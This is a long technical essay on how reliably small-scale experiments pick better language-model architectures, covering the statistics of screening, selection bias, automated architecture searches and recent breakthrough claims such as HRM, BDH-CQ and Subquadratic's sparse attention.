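Even when researchers measure ability directly, small models may not show which kind of linear attention to choose. In *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) compared seven designs at three sizes. They replaced the attention layers of trained transformers and taught each new model to imitate the original, using 3 billion tokens at every size. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, with ranks in brackets. The xLSTM is a modernised relative of the LSTM.

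| Design | 140 million | 360 million | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 41.3 (1) | 47.7 (1) | 57.6 (2) |
| KDA | 40.3 (2) | 43.9 (4) | 51.5 (6) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 (3) | 46.3 (2) | 59.2 (1) |
| Gated linear attention | 39.1 (4) | 45.6 (3) | 54.4 (5) |
| RetNet | 38.4 (5) | 43.7 (5) | 54.8 (4) |
| DeltaNet | 38.0 (6) | 41.5 (6) | 55.7 (3) |
| Plain linear attention | 32.7 (7) | 37.2 (7) | 44.6 (7) |

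The worst design stays the same across sizes and the top of the ranking is roughly stable, with Gated DeltaNet overtaking the xLSTM, but the middle changes much more than Haller and colleagues' description of the ranking as "remarkably stable" suggests. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation is 0.89 between the two smaller sizes but only 0.43 between the smallest and the largest. A laboratory that tested only the best two designs from the smallest size at the largest would have missed the eventual winner.

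KDA's fall to sixth place is hard to reconcile with its use in Kimi K3. The experiment may have suited KDA badly because the models took most of their weights from transformers and trained on texts only 512 tokens long. K3 also combines KDA with full attention, which these models lacked. In Haller and colleagues' later tests, only the gated designs with the delta rule (the overwriting step in Gated DeltaNet and KDA) kept precise recall over long texts, an advantage that KDA's benchmark average did not reflect.

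### Whether equal loss means equal ability

MiniMax's small models partly support the rule that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal ability. Full and linear attention did about equally well on most tasks. But the purely linear models failed at retrieval, even though their fitted loss was lower than that of the full-attention models. MiniMax could see this exception in models of 7 billion parameters or fewer because it ran a test that depended on exact recall.

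MiniMax has not published the loss of an equally large full-attention model trained on the same data, so we cannot tell whether the larger hybrid's reasoning deficits appeared at equal loss. The hybrid might have reasoned worse at equal loss, or its loss might also have been higher, as the fitted exponents would suggest. Only the first possibility would be evidence against the rule that equal loss brings equal ability.

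Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, tested the rule more directly. They compared full attention with six hybrids, three with sliding windows and three with recurrent layers, in models of 15 to 104 million parameters, and checked two of the designs at 477 million. All the designs had nearly the same loss on ordinary web text. Their scores on a measure of how well they used long texts differed widely after short training but converged as training continued, up to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

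The full-attention layers explain both results. When Qiao and colleagues limited those layers to about 2,000 tokens, performance on long texts fell sharply, but the same limit on the other layers made little difference. The hybrids with the largest windows learned long-range retrieval most slowly, probably because a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training in retrieving information from further back.

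On this evidence, two designs can have equal loss but differ in ability for a long time before the difference disappears. Even the shortest runs used 100 tokens per parameter, five times Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation, so a typical small test would stop before the difference disappeared. However, the models were tiny, and half of their layers used full attention, compared with an eighth in MiniMax's hybrid, so they provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning in a large model with a much smaller share of such layers.

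### Training that breaks down at scale

A design can also fail in a large model because training becomes unstable. The loss may suddenly jump, sometimes without recovering, even though the same design trained smoothly in a small model. HybridNorm, for example, broke down at 3 billion parameters when Zhao and colleagues retested it.

When MiniMax enlarged its mixture-of-experts models, it ran into a related problem called routing collapse, in which the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts. Each group of processors handled only a small batch of text, so the load on its experts fluctuated widely. Balancing the load across groups reduced the number of tokens that overloaded experts discarded.

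Instability can also keep developers from using a design that would otherwise be better. Most use pre-norm partly because it trains more stably than post-norm. MiniMax compared the two in models with 60 billion parameters, 9.3 billion of them used per token, using DeepNorm to keep the post-norm model stable. The post-norm model scored 50.2 on MMLU against 43.9 for pre-norm, and it did better on every other benchmark except one, where the two were practically equal. DeepNorm makes this a different design from the post-norm that did worse in Lourie and colleagues' small models, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a laboratory that had rejected post-norm in small models would probably not have tested it in large ones.

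Some faults appear only in a later stage of training. Sun recalls that lightning attention had serious precision problems during the reinforcement learning of M1, MiniMax's reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A recurrent state may be especially prone to precision problems because rounding errors can carry over from one token to the next. The team had already chosen the architecture when the problems appeared, and it found the cause only after going back to analyse lightning attention's numerical behaviour.

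## How often cheap tests of many designs pick the wrong one

Even if designs kept the same ranking as models grew, researchers using small tests would still pick some wrong ones, because every measurement contains error. The chance of being misled is small when they test a single design, but when they screen hundreds they should expect several false winners, which can easily outnumber the real improvements.

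### Screening as a statistical test

A screening test can pass a worthless design, which is a false positive, or fail a good one, which is a false negative. The test's power is the share of good designs that pass.

Suppose a laboratory screens 200 candidate designs, of which 2 are better than the baseline. The test has 80% power and passes 5% of the designs that are no better. On average, 1.6 of the better designs and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 of the others pass. Only about 14% of the designs that pass are real improvements, even though the test rejects 95% of those that are no better, because so few of the candidates were better than the baseline.

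A second test of the designs that passed helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| Stage | Good designs left | Worthless designs left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| After one test | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| After a second, independent test | 1.28 | 0.5 | 72% |
| After a second test that shares flaws with the first | 1.28 | 5.2 | 20% |

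The second test needs only about 12 more runs, but it also rejects some good designs. Each good design has a 64% chance of passing both tests.

A stricter first test is a poor substitute. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a test that passed only 1% of the worthless designs would have a power of about 56%, down from its earlier level, and 36% of the designs that passed would be real improvements. The laboratory could restore the power by training every candidate four times, which halves the random error, but that would take 800 runs and half of the designs that passed would still be worthless.

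All these figures depend on how many of the designs are good. If 20 of the 200 were good, 64% of the designs that passed a single test would be good. Nobody knows what share of untested ideas are good, but 1% is plausible, because Zhao and colleagues counted only two real improvements among 19 published modifications, which had already passed a test by their inventors.

### Why a second test is rarely independent

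A laboratory usually runs its second test in the same codebase, on the same kind of text and with the same baseline and tuning rules. If the baseline's learning rate is too low in both tests, a design that is no better than the baseline can appear better both times.

The last row of the table shows the result if half of the 9.9 false positives passed the first test because of a flaw that both tests share. These designs all pass the second test, along with 5% of the other false positives, so 5.2 worthless designs remain and only a fifth of the final selection is good. Shared flaws also affect false negatives, since a good design that failed the first test because the standard settings didn't suit it will probably fail again.

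A larger second test can still share the first test's flaws. Using a different codebase, dataset or team removes more of them. When Melis and colleagues retested a recurrent cell that an automated search had selected on one small dataset, the cell fell further behind the LSTM on a second dataset.

### Noise, bias and the best of many

Noise is error that changes from run to run, for example with the random initial weights or the order of the training text. Averaging n runs shrinks it by a factor of √n. Bias is error in the same direction in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If the baseline is badly tuned, for example, averaging a hundred runs gives a precise but wrong estimate of how much a new design helps.

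When researchers compare models by loss, bias can be a much larger problem than random variation between runs. In the 2021 retest of transformer modifications, the loss of identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer, that is equivalent to only about 2% of compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP. By contrast, correcting a single learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

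Noise does more harm when researchers pick the best of many results, because this causes selection bias. Among 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline, the luckiest will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better. At least one will almost certainly pass a test that lets through 5% of such candidates, since the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The luckiest candidate's average lead grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000 and about 4 for 25,000. With a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the luckiest of 100 would seem to save about 6% of compute, so luck can produce a small apparent improvement in loss but not a large one.

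Selection also exaggerates the gains of good designs, because a design is more likely to come first if its error happened to be in its favour. Suppose the candidates' true advantages average zero with a standard deviation of s, the errors have a standard deviation of e, and both are normally distributed. The best estimate of a candidate's true advantage is then its measured advantage multiplied by

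s²/(s² + e²).

If s and e are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage comes from random error. A laboratory that next trains the winner at a larger size will see the gain shrink and may blame scale. To separate the effect of selection from that of scale, it can first retrain the winner at the original size, because the new run's random error played no part in the selection.

### How accurate small tests have been

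Ai2's *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice, although it compared training datasets, not architectures. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random starting points. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters. The 150-million-parameter models each took about 2% of the compute of the largest, and their scores correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

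The researchers tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than a simple ranking at one size. In theory, scaling laws should have an advantage, because a ranking at one size cannot predict a crossover. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. The success of the simple ranking suggests that real crossovers were fairly uncommon.

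Accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Very small models could predict the better dataset for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the largest models did better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues explain that a benchmark is useful for choosing between datasets if scores differ much more between datasets than between identical runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs reached two percentage points for some datasets on most benchmarks. With that much noise, the candidate that scored best on a single benchmark, out of 100 equally good ones, would seem five points better than it is.

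When the researchers recorded the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, the accuracy of their picks rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests. It didn't improve on two mathematics tests. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

If comparisons of architectures with a baseline were also wrong one time in five, in both directions, an average of 1.6 good designs and 39.6 worthless ones would pass out of the 200 candidates, so only 4% of the designs that passed would be real improvements. This probably overstates the problem, because many worthless designs are clearly worse than the baseline and would rarely pass. But choosing between the top few candidates is harder than ranking an average pair, since the best candidates tend to perform similarly.

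In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested changes to the architecture and data of recommendation models, which predict what users will click on. For each change, they measured the relative difference in error from the baseline in a version of the model that took 79–88% less compute. They used that result to predict the difference at full size. They also trained the baseline repeatedly to find the noise floor, below which a difference can't be told apart from random variation between training runs.

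The researchers tested 14 changes on the smaller of two company models, and the six with effects above the noise floor came out in the right order. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the small and full-size results was 0.76, or 0.80 when the researchers also extrapolated the training curves. On a model that used 35 times as much computation per example, the correlation for seven changes was 0.71. If effects are normally distributed, correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 mean that about 76–80% of pairs are in the right order, which is close to Ai2's result. However, these small versions used 12–21% of the full compute, and tests of designs for leading language models typically require much further extrapolation.

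The way the researchers shrank a model also mattered. They repeated the experiment on four public recommendation models, testing ten changes on each. For one of these, DeepFM, halving the number of rows in its lookup tables gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full-size results. When they halved the width of the entries as well, the correlation was −0.49, so the small model tended to rank the changes backwards. No single way of shrinking worked best for all four models.

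Wesanekar and colleagues deal with this by testing several ways of shrinking the model on changes whose full-size effects they already know. A laboratory with an unfamiliar architecture has no such record, so they recommend checking some of the small-model results at full size.

### Searches run by software

Software can now propose and test many designs, which increases the risk of selection bias. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary algorithm that started from copies of the transformer and randomly changed their basic operations. In later searches, language models propose the changes. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs new forms of linear attention. Fortune (March 2026) reported on autoresearch, an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding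 agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a similar task to 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Search | Designs or changes tested | Model size in the search | Largest model tested | Result in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
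| Primer | About 25,000 | 35 million parameters | 1.9 billion parameters | Matched a transformer with a third of the compute |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 20 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | Best design 0.97 points above the baseline on 14 benchmarks |
| Autoresearch | About 700 | 12 layers | 24 layers | 11% less training time |
| Liu and colleagues | 63 | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 1.9% lower perplexity than the baseline on WikiText |

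None of the four tested its finds above 2 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

Primer has the strongest evidence of the four because the team tested it under new conditions after the search. They retrained the top 100 candidates on the original task, chose one, and tested it in two other codebases and on other datasets and processors without further tuning. In every test at the original size, it reached the transformer's final quality at least 1.7 times as fast. At 537 million parameters, it was 4.2 times as efficient as a published transformer but only twice as efficient as one with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so about half of the larger figure reflects an outdated baseline.

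The winning design also contained changes that didn't help. It multiplied some internal values by −1.12, which made no difference, and it shared weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt performance. An evolutionary search selects whole designs, so useless parts can survive alongside good ones. A much wider feed-forward network helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. So and colleagues removed parts one at a time and traced most of the gain to two simple changes, squaring the output of the ReLU activation and adding small convolutions to attention. Neither appears in Zhao and colleagues' description of the standard baseline of 2026, which still uses SwiGLU. Their absence is only weak evidence against them, since developers don't adopt every design that works.

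Autoresearch kept any change that improved a training run of at most five minutes, and built the next test on it. This rule can keep changes that scored well by luck along with those that really help. The agent kept about 20 changes, which together cut the training time of the 24-layer model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Schmid writes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that all of them carried over to the larger model, but the 11% is for the whole set and doesn't show which changes helped. He also cautions that this was not a controlled study. Several of the changes were to AdamW's settings, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights, so part of the gain came from better tuning, even though Karpathy had considered the code well tuned.

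ASI-Arch screened its designs in three stages. At 20 million parameters, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs beat the baseline, DeltaNet, and passed the other checks. The team tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 succeeded, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The first stage eliminated only about a quarter of the designs. The pass rate was high partly because each new design started from an earlier successful one. A language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty made up a third of each design's score.

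Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they take this as a sign that more compute brings more breakthroughs. A test with a constant rate of false positives would produce the same pattern. The paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, was a strong claim for results of this size. A later paper, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), reports the same counts of 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it probably describes the same search and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

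At 1.3 billion parameters, the five final designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new benchmarks as evidence against overfitting. But selection bias would also produce a gain that shrinks by more than half on new benchmarks.

Noise makes both figures hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, a later, human-designed version of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, mostly because of a 6.6-point difference on BoolQ. If one benchmark can move the average that far, differences of less than a point are weak evidence. The perplexity results are more convincing, since all five designs had 2–7% lower perplexity than DeltaNet on WikiText. But they also trained more slowly, so DeltaNet could have processed 21–48% more text in the same time.

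The search by Liu and colleagues compared designs at equal training compute and rejected any that trained more than 20% slower than the baseline. Its winner scored 21 points above the baseline on the search's own retrieval test. On the full retrieval test, the lead was 4 points at the same model size and 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters. Much of the drop from 21 points to 4 probably occurred because the two tests used different scoring, and the winner may also have had a lucky training run. Scale can't explain that drop, because the model size didn't change, and sampling error was only about 2 points for the 768 questions in the search's test. The winner's lead in perplexity on WikiText was steadier, at 3.1% in the small model and 1.9% in the larger one.

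The agents also ran a search that scored designs only on how well they predicted text in WikiText and another collection, LAMBADA. The winning design had 15% lower perplexity than the baseline on LAMBADA but only 1% lower on WikiText, and it scored 1.4 points below the baseline on common-sense questions. A search tends to find designs that do well on the measure it uses, so a confirmation run with the same measure can repeat the mistake.

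## Whether noisy small-scale tests would delay recognition of a breakthrough

A laboratory that cheaply tests hundreds of designs may well collect more false winners than real ones, and a breakthrough could sit among them unnoticed. The argument that this would delay its recognition has four steps:

1. Small tests decide which designs get a trial in a large model.
2. Most wins in small tests are false, so researchers discount them.
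3. A breakthrough's first small result would look like all the other wins.
4. Researchers would therefore recognise the breakthrough late.

Whether noisy small-scale tests would delay recognition of a breakthrough depends mainly on how large its gain is in a small model. A design that cuts the required compute to an eighth is easy to distinguish from one that saves a tenth, but a design whose gain is small or negative in small models and grows with scale could easily be overlooked.

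### Routes around the small test

Large laboratories judge most new designs by small tests, because few developers would build their largest model around a design that had lost to the baseline at small scale. This mattered less in 2017, when a small test and a leading model were nearly the same size. The first transformer took only days to train on eight graphics processors. Today a leading model can use a million or more times as much compute as a small test.

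Another way to get a new design into a large model is to convert a finished one. The Miami company Subquadratic replaced the attention in an existing open-weight model, so it had a large model to show without training one from scratch.

A breakthrough could also gain recognition through investors. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes start-ups that expect something other than ever larger language models to match human intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded one of them, AMI Labs. Instead of predicting the next word, the systems he wants to build would predict an abstract summary of what happens next in the world. Some of these alternatives are still largely theoretical, so their backers can't be waiting for them to beat a well-tuned transformer at small scale.

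### Discounting a claim without ignoring it

Researchers have good reason to doubt most improvements found in small models, but a doubtful claim can still be worth testing. If surprising claims each have only a 1% chance of being true, a hundred of them would include one real breakthrough on average. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $3 per chip-hour for its own estimates. At that price, a day on eight H200 chips costs $576, so retesting a hundred claims for a day each would cost about $58,000 in chip time.

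Labour is the larger obstacle to retesting. Someone has to implement each unfamiliar design correctly and then tune both it and the baseline, which can take hundreds of runs. Researchers therefore have to choose which claims to retest, and they are more likely to pick dramatic ones.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network, drew over 4 million views on the social network X after its release in June 2025, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The business site Verdict reports that when Subquadratic announced its model, one engineer called it either "the biggest breakthrough since the transformer" or "the Theranos of AI". Outsiders tested the claims about both models. A design that saved 20% of the transformer's compute would not attract that kind of attention, even if the saving would grow with scale.

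### How far a large gain stands out

In very small models, a modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and an early transformer, without the four later refinements, needed about a sixth. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the other changes they examined reduced compute by a factor of less than 1.5.

The difference is just as clear in the loss. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the fitted scaling laws put the modern transformer's loss 0.62 nats below the LSTM's. With the random variation seen in the 2021 retest, the luckiest of 100 worthless designs would appear to lead by only about 0.013 nats. The transformer's lead is about fifty times that, too large for noise to hide or produce.

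A biased test can hide a large improvement. Dropout alone raised the loss of Gundlach and colleagues' small LSTM by 0.6 nats. If a new architecture inherited a setting that hurt it as much, while the baseline ran with good settings, the test would hide an advantage as large as the transformer's.

A weak baseline, by contrast, can make an ordinary design look like a breakthrough. Primer's gain, for example, looked about twice as large against an outdated transformer as against an up-to-date one. A breakthrough as large as the transformer would therefore stand out against a well-tuned baseline, but perhaps not among the headline figures that inventors publish.

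### Breakthroughs missing from the record

We know about the transformer because it succeeded, so it may be a misleading example. If a better design did poorly in its first small test and nobody tried it again, it would not be among the known successes. We therefore can't use the large early gains of famous breakthroughs to estimate how many better designs showed no such gains at first.

Researchers have, however, recognised some breakthroughs late. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s. According to Transformer, researchers had largely turned to hand-written rules by 1971, and neural networks succeeded only decades later. Noisy tests were probably not the main reason for the delay, since the networks that did so needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1971.

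Another way to look for missed breakthroughs is to train larger versions of designs that lost in small models. In Tay and colleagues' comparison of eleven alternatives to the transformer, six were behind it at the smallest size tested, and all six were still behind at the largest. But six cases are too few to establish that such designs rarely overtake the transformer at larger sizes. Even if 30% of them did, a sample of six would include none that did about 12% of the time.

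The six were also published designs, so someone had already found them promising. A random sample of the designs that a laboratory's small tests had rejected would give a better estimate. The laboratory would have to train them at several larger sizes and tune each one again, which is expensive for designs it expects to fail.

### Whether rising compute solves the problem

Gundlach and colleagues argue that innovations whose gains grow with compute can look modest in small models, which makes them hard to identify before researchers commit a lot of compute. Limits on compute would then hinder the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

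Forethought agrees that such gains are important but expects rising compute to make them obvious. It argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a very poor implementation would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000. It also argues that larger experiments reduce the research judgement needed to spot a good design.

The fitted laws for the two architectures allow a rough check. Suppose a clumsy implementation wastes 90% of the transformer's compute. The table shows the transformer's lead over the LSTM with this implementation and with a good one, when both architectures use the same total compute. The times are calculated assuming that each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak. Very small models would run less efficiently.

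| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s | Lead of a good implementation (nats) | Lead of a clumsy implementation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 30 seconds | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2 hours | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 1 day | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The middle row is roughly the compute used to train the larger transformer of 2017, assuming each of its eight processors sustained about 9.5 × 10¹² operations a second for three and a half days. Eight H100s can now provide about 13 times as much in one day.

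The good implementation's lead in loss hardly changes, but the clumsy one's lead becomes much clearer. A lead of 0.36 nats is far harder to dismiss as a tuning error than one of 0.08 nats. Many university groups could afford the experiment.

This supports Forethought's argument, though the bottom row extends the LSTM's law to 3,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. More compute makes a good design easier to recognise in a test, but the argument also assumes that someone thinks of the design and tries it at the larger size.

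### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Recent claims show what delays recognition in practice. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, has only 27 million parameters and combines a slow planning module with a fast module for details. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

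ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured HRM's score at 32% on puzzles that aren't available online. It considered this impressive for such a small model, and thought the drop from 41% was large but not a sign of severe overfitting. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, HRM scored 2%.

The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. That gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more compute.

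Other parts of the system contributed more. HRM feeds its answer back into the network and refines it several times. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Training on the example pairs from the test puzzles also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained HRM on those pairs alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%. The training was fair because the test answers stayed hidden, but HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

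The later Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, supports this explanation. It is a single network with about 7 million parameters, and it outperforms HRM without using two modules, scoring about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) also ask how much of this model's score comes from its architecture and how much from extra computation during the test or assumptions specific to the puzzles.

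HRM's score was largely real, but its architecture was not the main reason for it. Checking this did not require a large model. The official ARC-AGI-1 run, including training, took about nine hours and cost $148.50.

Researchers would have to compare HRM with a tuned transformer at equal compute, on ordinary text and at several sizes, to find out whether the hierarchy helps beyond these puzzles. Engdahl and colleagues cite a follow-up, HRM-Text, which applied the idea to a billion-parameter language model and reported strong benchmark results. A test at that size is more informative, but crediting the architecture for the results requires the same kind of controlled comparison.

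### BDH-CQ

Pathway, an AI company, makes a similar claim for BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model. It stores what it learns from a puzzle's examples in a recurrent memory, then repeatedly updates an internal state before answering. Unlike HRM, it can attempt a new puzzle without further training. It solved 118 (29.5%) of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each.

Many models score much higher than BDH-CQ, so the main claim is about cost. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 per puzzle. They put this at about one eleventh of the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna after a July 2026 price cut. Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting.

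The cost advantage may be smaller than that. In another part of the paper, the setting that solved the same 118 puzzles cost $0.00265 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper. The comparison also sets Pathway's hardware costs against OpenAI's customer prices, and a model trained on puzzles against one built for general use.

None of this shows how BDH-CQ compares with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles. The HRM analysis suggests that such a transformer should also refine its answer repeatedly. In BDH-CQ, more internal computation raised the score from 21% to 29.5%, so repeated refinement may account for much of the result here too.

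Outside checks have focused on reproducing the score, which doesn't show that the architecture caused it. Co-authors from New York University and Bielik AI reproduced the score without access to the model's weights. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, also replicated it. The article describes Richard Zhong of New York University as an independent verifier, although he is a co-author of the paper.

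There is even less evidence about larger models. Engdahl and colleagues write, without giving data, that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters followed "Transformer-like scaling laws", but Live Science describes 600 billion parameters as a size Pathway plans to reach. If the scaling exponent matches the transformer's, any advantage would stay about constant as compute grew.

Secrecy is a much greater obstacle here than noise. A controlled comparison with a 150-million-parameter transformer would be cheap and would settle most of the question about the architecture, but others can't easily run one because Pathway keeps the model's dimensions, update rules and full training recipe secret. A score on hidden puzzles would also help, but when ARC Prize tested HRM, it accepted only open-source systems of this kind for verification.

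### Subquadratic's long texts

Subquadratic's claim concerns a much larger model. *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical*, which the company published in May 2026, introduced a form of sparse attention. The company says the computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The difficult part is choosing which earlier tokens to look up, because a simple method would compare every token with every other, which is the computation sparse attention is meant to avoid.

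*SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, gives the measured savings for a single attention layer. The new layer needs about half the operations of full attention at 32,000 tokens and 64.5 times fewer at a million. The two run equally fast at about 16,000 tokens, and the new layer is 56 times faster at a million.

This gain grows with the length of the text, but not necessarily with training compute. Even a very large model would benefit little if it were trained on short texts. The measurements also cover only the attention layer, so the saving for a whole model is smaller.

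The model's abilities are harder to attribute. It scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but it presumably inherited much of that knowledge from the original model. Ramirez and colleagues report that some earlier versions got better at finding information but worse at questions that require knowledge, and that restoring the balance took further training. The right baseline would be the original model with full attention and the same additional training.

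The model found a planted statement in 49 of 50 texts, each about 12 million tokens long. It also scored 99.12% on RULER, a broader set of retrieval tasks, at 128,000 tokens. These results are strong, but MiniMax's partly linear models had also passed planted-statement tests before larger versions showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning.

Subquadratic says that the data company Appen independently verified its benchmark results. Such checks matter because on an earlier test of retrieving several facts from a long text, Subquadratic reported a score of 83 for a research version but a verified score of 65.9 for the production model. According to Verdict, nobody had verified the central claim that the compute needed to select tokens also grows in proportion to text length.

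Subquadratic has since begun selling Savant 1.4, a model that accepts 4 million tokens, for $0.10 per million input tokens. That is a twentieth of the price it lists for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. A low price is weak evidence of an efficient architecture, because a company can sell below cost or use a smaller model. Outsiders could learn more by timing the whole mechanism, including the selection step, on texts of increasing length. They could also compare the converted model with its full-attention counterpart on problems that require many connected facts from a long text.

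### Which breakthroughs would come late

Noise is unlikely to hide a breakthrough that is large from the start. If a new architecture needs an eighth of the baseline's compute, a single fair comparison is enough to show the advantage, and a second team can repeat the test with little compute. Recognition could still be delayed if the first implementation is badly tuned, the inventors keep the details secret, or researchers have grown tired of similar claims that turned out to rest on weak baselines. Publishing the code and a comparison with a tuned transformer of the same size would remove most of these obstacles.

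A modest gain that grows with compute is much easier to miss. Suppose a design's gain is 1.2 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 2.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.6 at 10²⁵. That growth is faster than the 11% that Chen and colleagues' results imply for their best transformer variant, but much slower than the roughly 90% for the transformer over the LSTM.

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, this design's loss is only 0.04 nats lower than a modern transformer's. Repeated runs could show that the gap isn't noise, but they couldn't rule out a slightly better learning rate as the cause. Many worthless or only mildly useful designs would show the same gap, so a laboratory could reasonably set this one aside.

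A larger test, at 10²⁰ FLOP, would reveal the difference, because the lead would be 0.09 nats, compared with only 0.02 for a design with a constant gain of 1.2. A lead in loss that widens as compute rises is therefore a strong sign of a growing gain, provided that both designs are equally well tuned at each size. The larger run would take about nine hours on eight H100s, although tuning would take many more runs. Screening that keeps only the designs with the biggest leads at one size would miss this kind of breakthrough, but promoting a few modest winners at random to larger tests would sometimes catch it.

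The longest delays would affect a design that performs worse than the baseline until models reach a certain size. Even an accurate small-scale test would reject such a design, so noise isn't the cause of the delay, and repeating the test would only make researchers more confident in their mistake. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning has a similar threshold. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, so the method may do little for very small models. Reinforcement learning is a training method, not an architecture, and Forethought describes the evidence as suggestive.

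Someone might find such a design early through theory, luck or a willingness to try it in a large model despite poor results in small ones. Otherwise, it would go unrecognized until ordinary experiments reached the crossover. If the compute for those experiments grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate for notable models, they would reach a crossover at 1,000 times today's test size in about five years. If their compute stopped growing, they might never reach it.

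## How quickly a laboratory would trust a new architecture

A laboratory that has noticed a promising design still has to decide whether to use it in its next large model. Even a fairly large test run takes only a few days on a leading laboratory's hardware, so most of the delay before that decision probably comes from tuning the design, writing software for it and checking how it behaves in later stages of training.

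### From small runs to the full run

Researchers can build confidence in stages. They tune the new design and the baseline in small models, train both at several sizes, and fit a trend to the results. If the trend favors the new design, they test it in a much larger model before committing the full budget.

The table gives a rough cost for each stage, assuming a full run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, H100s that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and $3 per chip-hour. The first row is the search that Lourie and colleagues recommend, with 256 configurations at each of four small sizes. The second row is an estimate for a series of test models at the Chinese company Ant Group.

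| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned small runs | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 seconds | $80 |
| Series of several sizes | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 5 minutes | $2,500 |
| Large confirmation run | 10²⁴ | 3 days | $2 million |
| Full run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | $1 billion |

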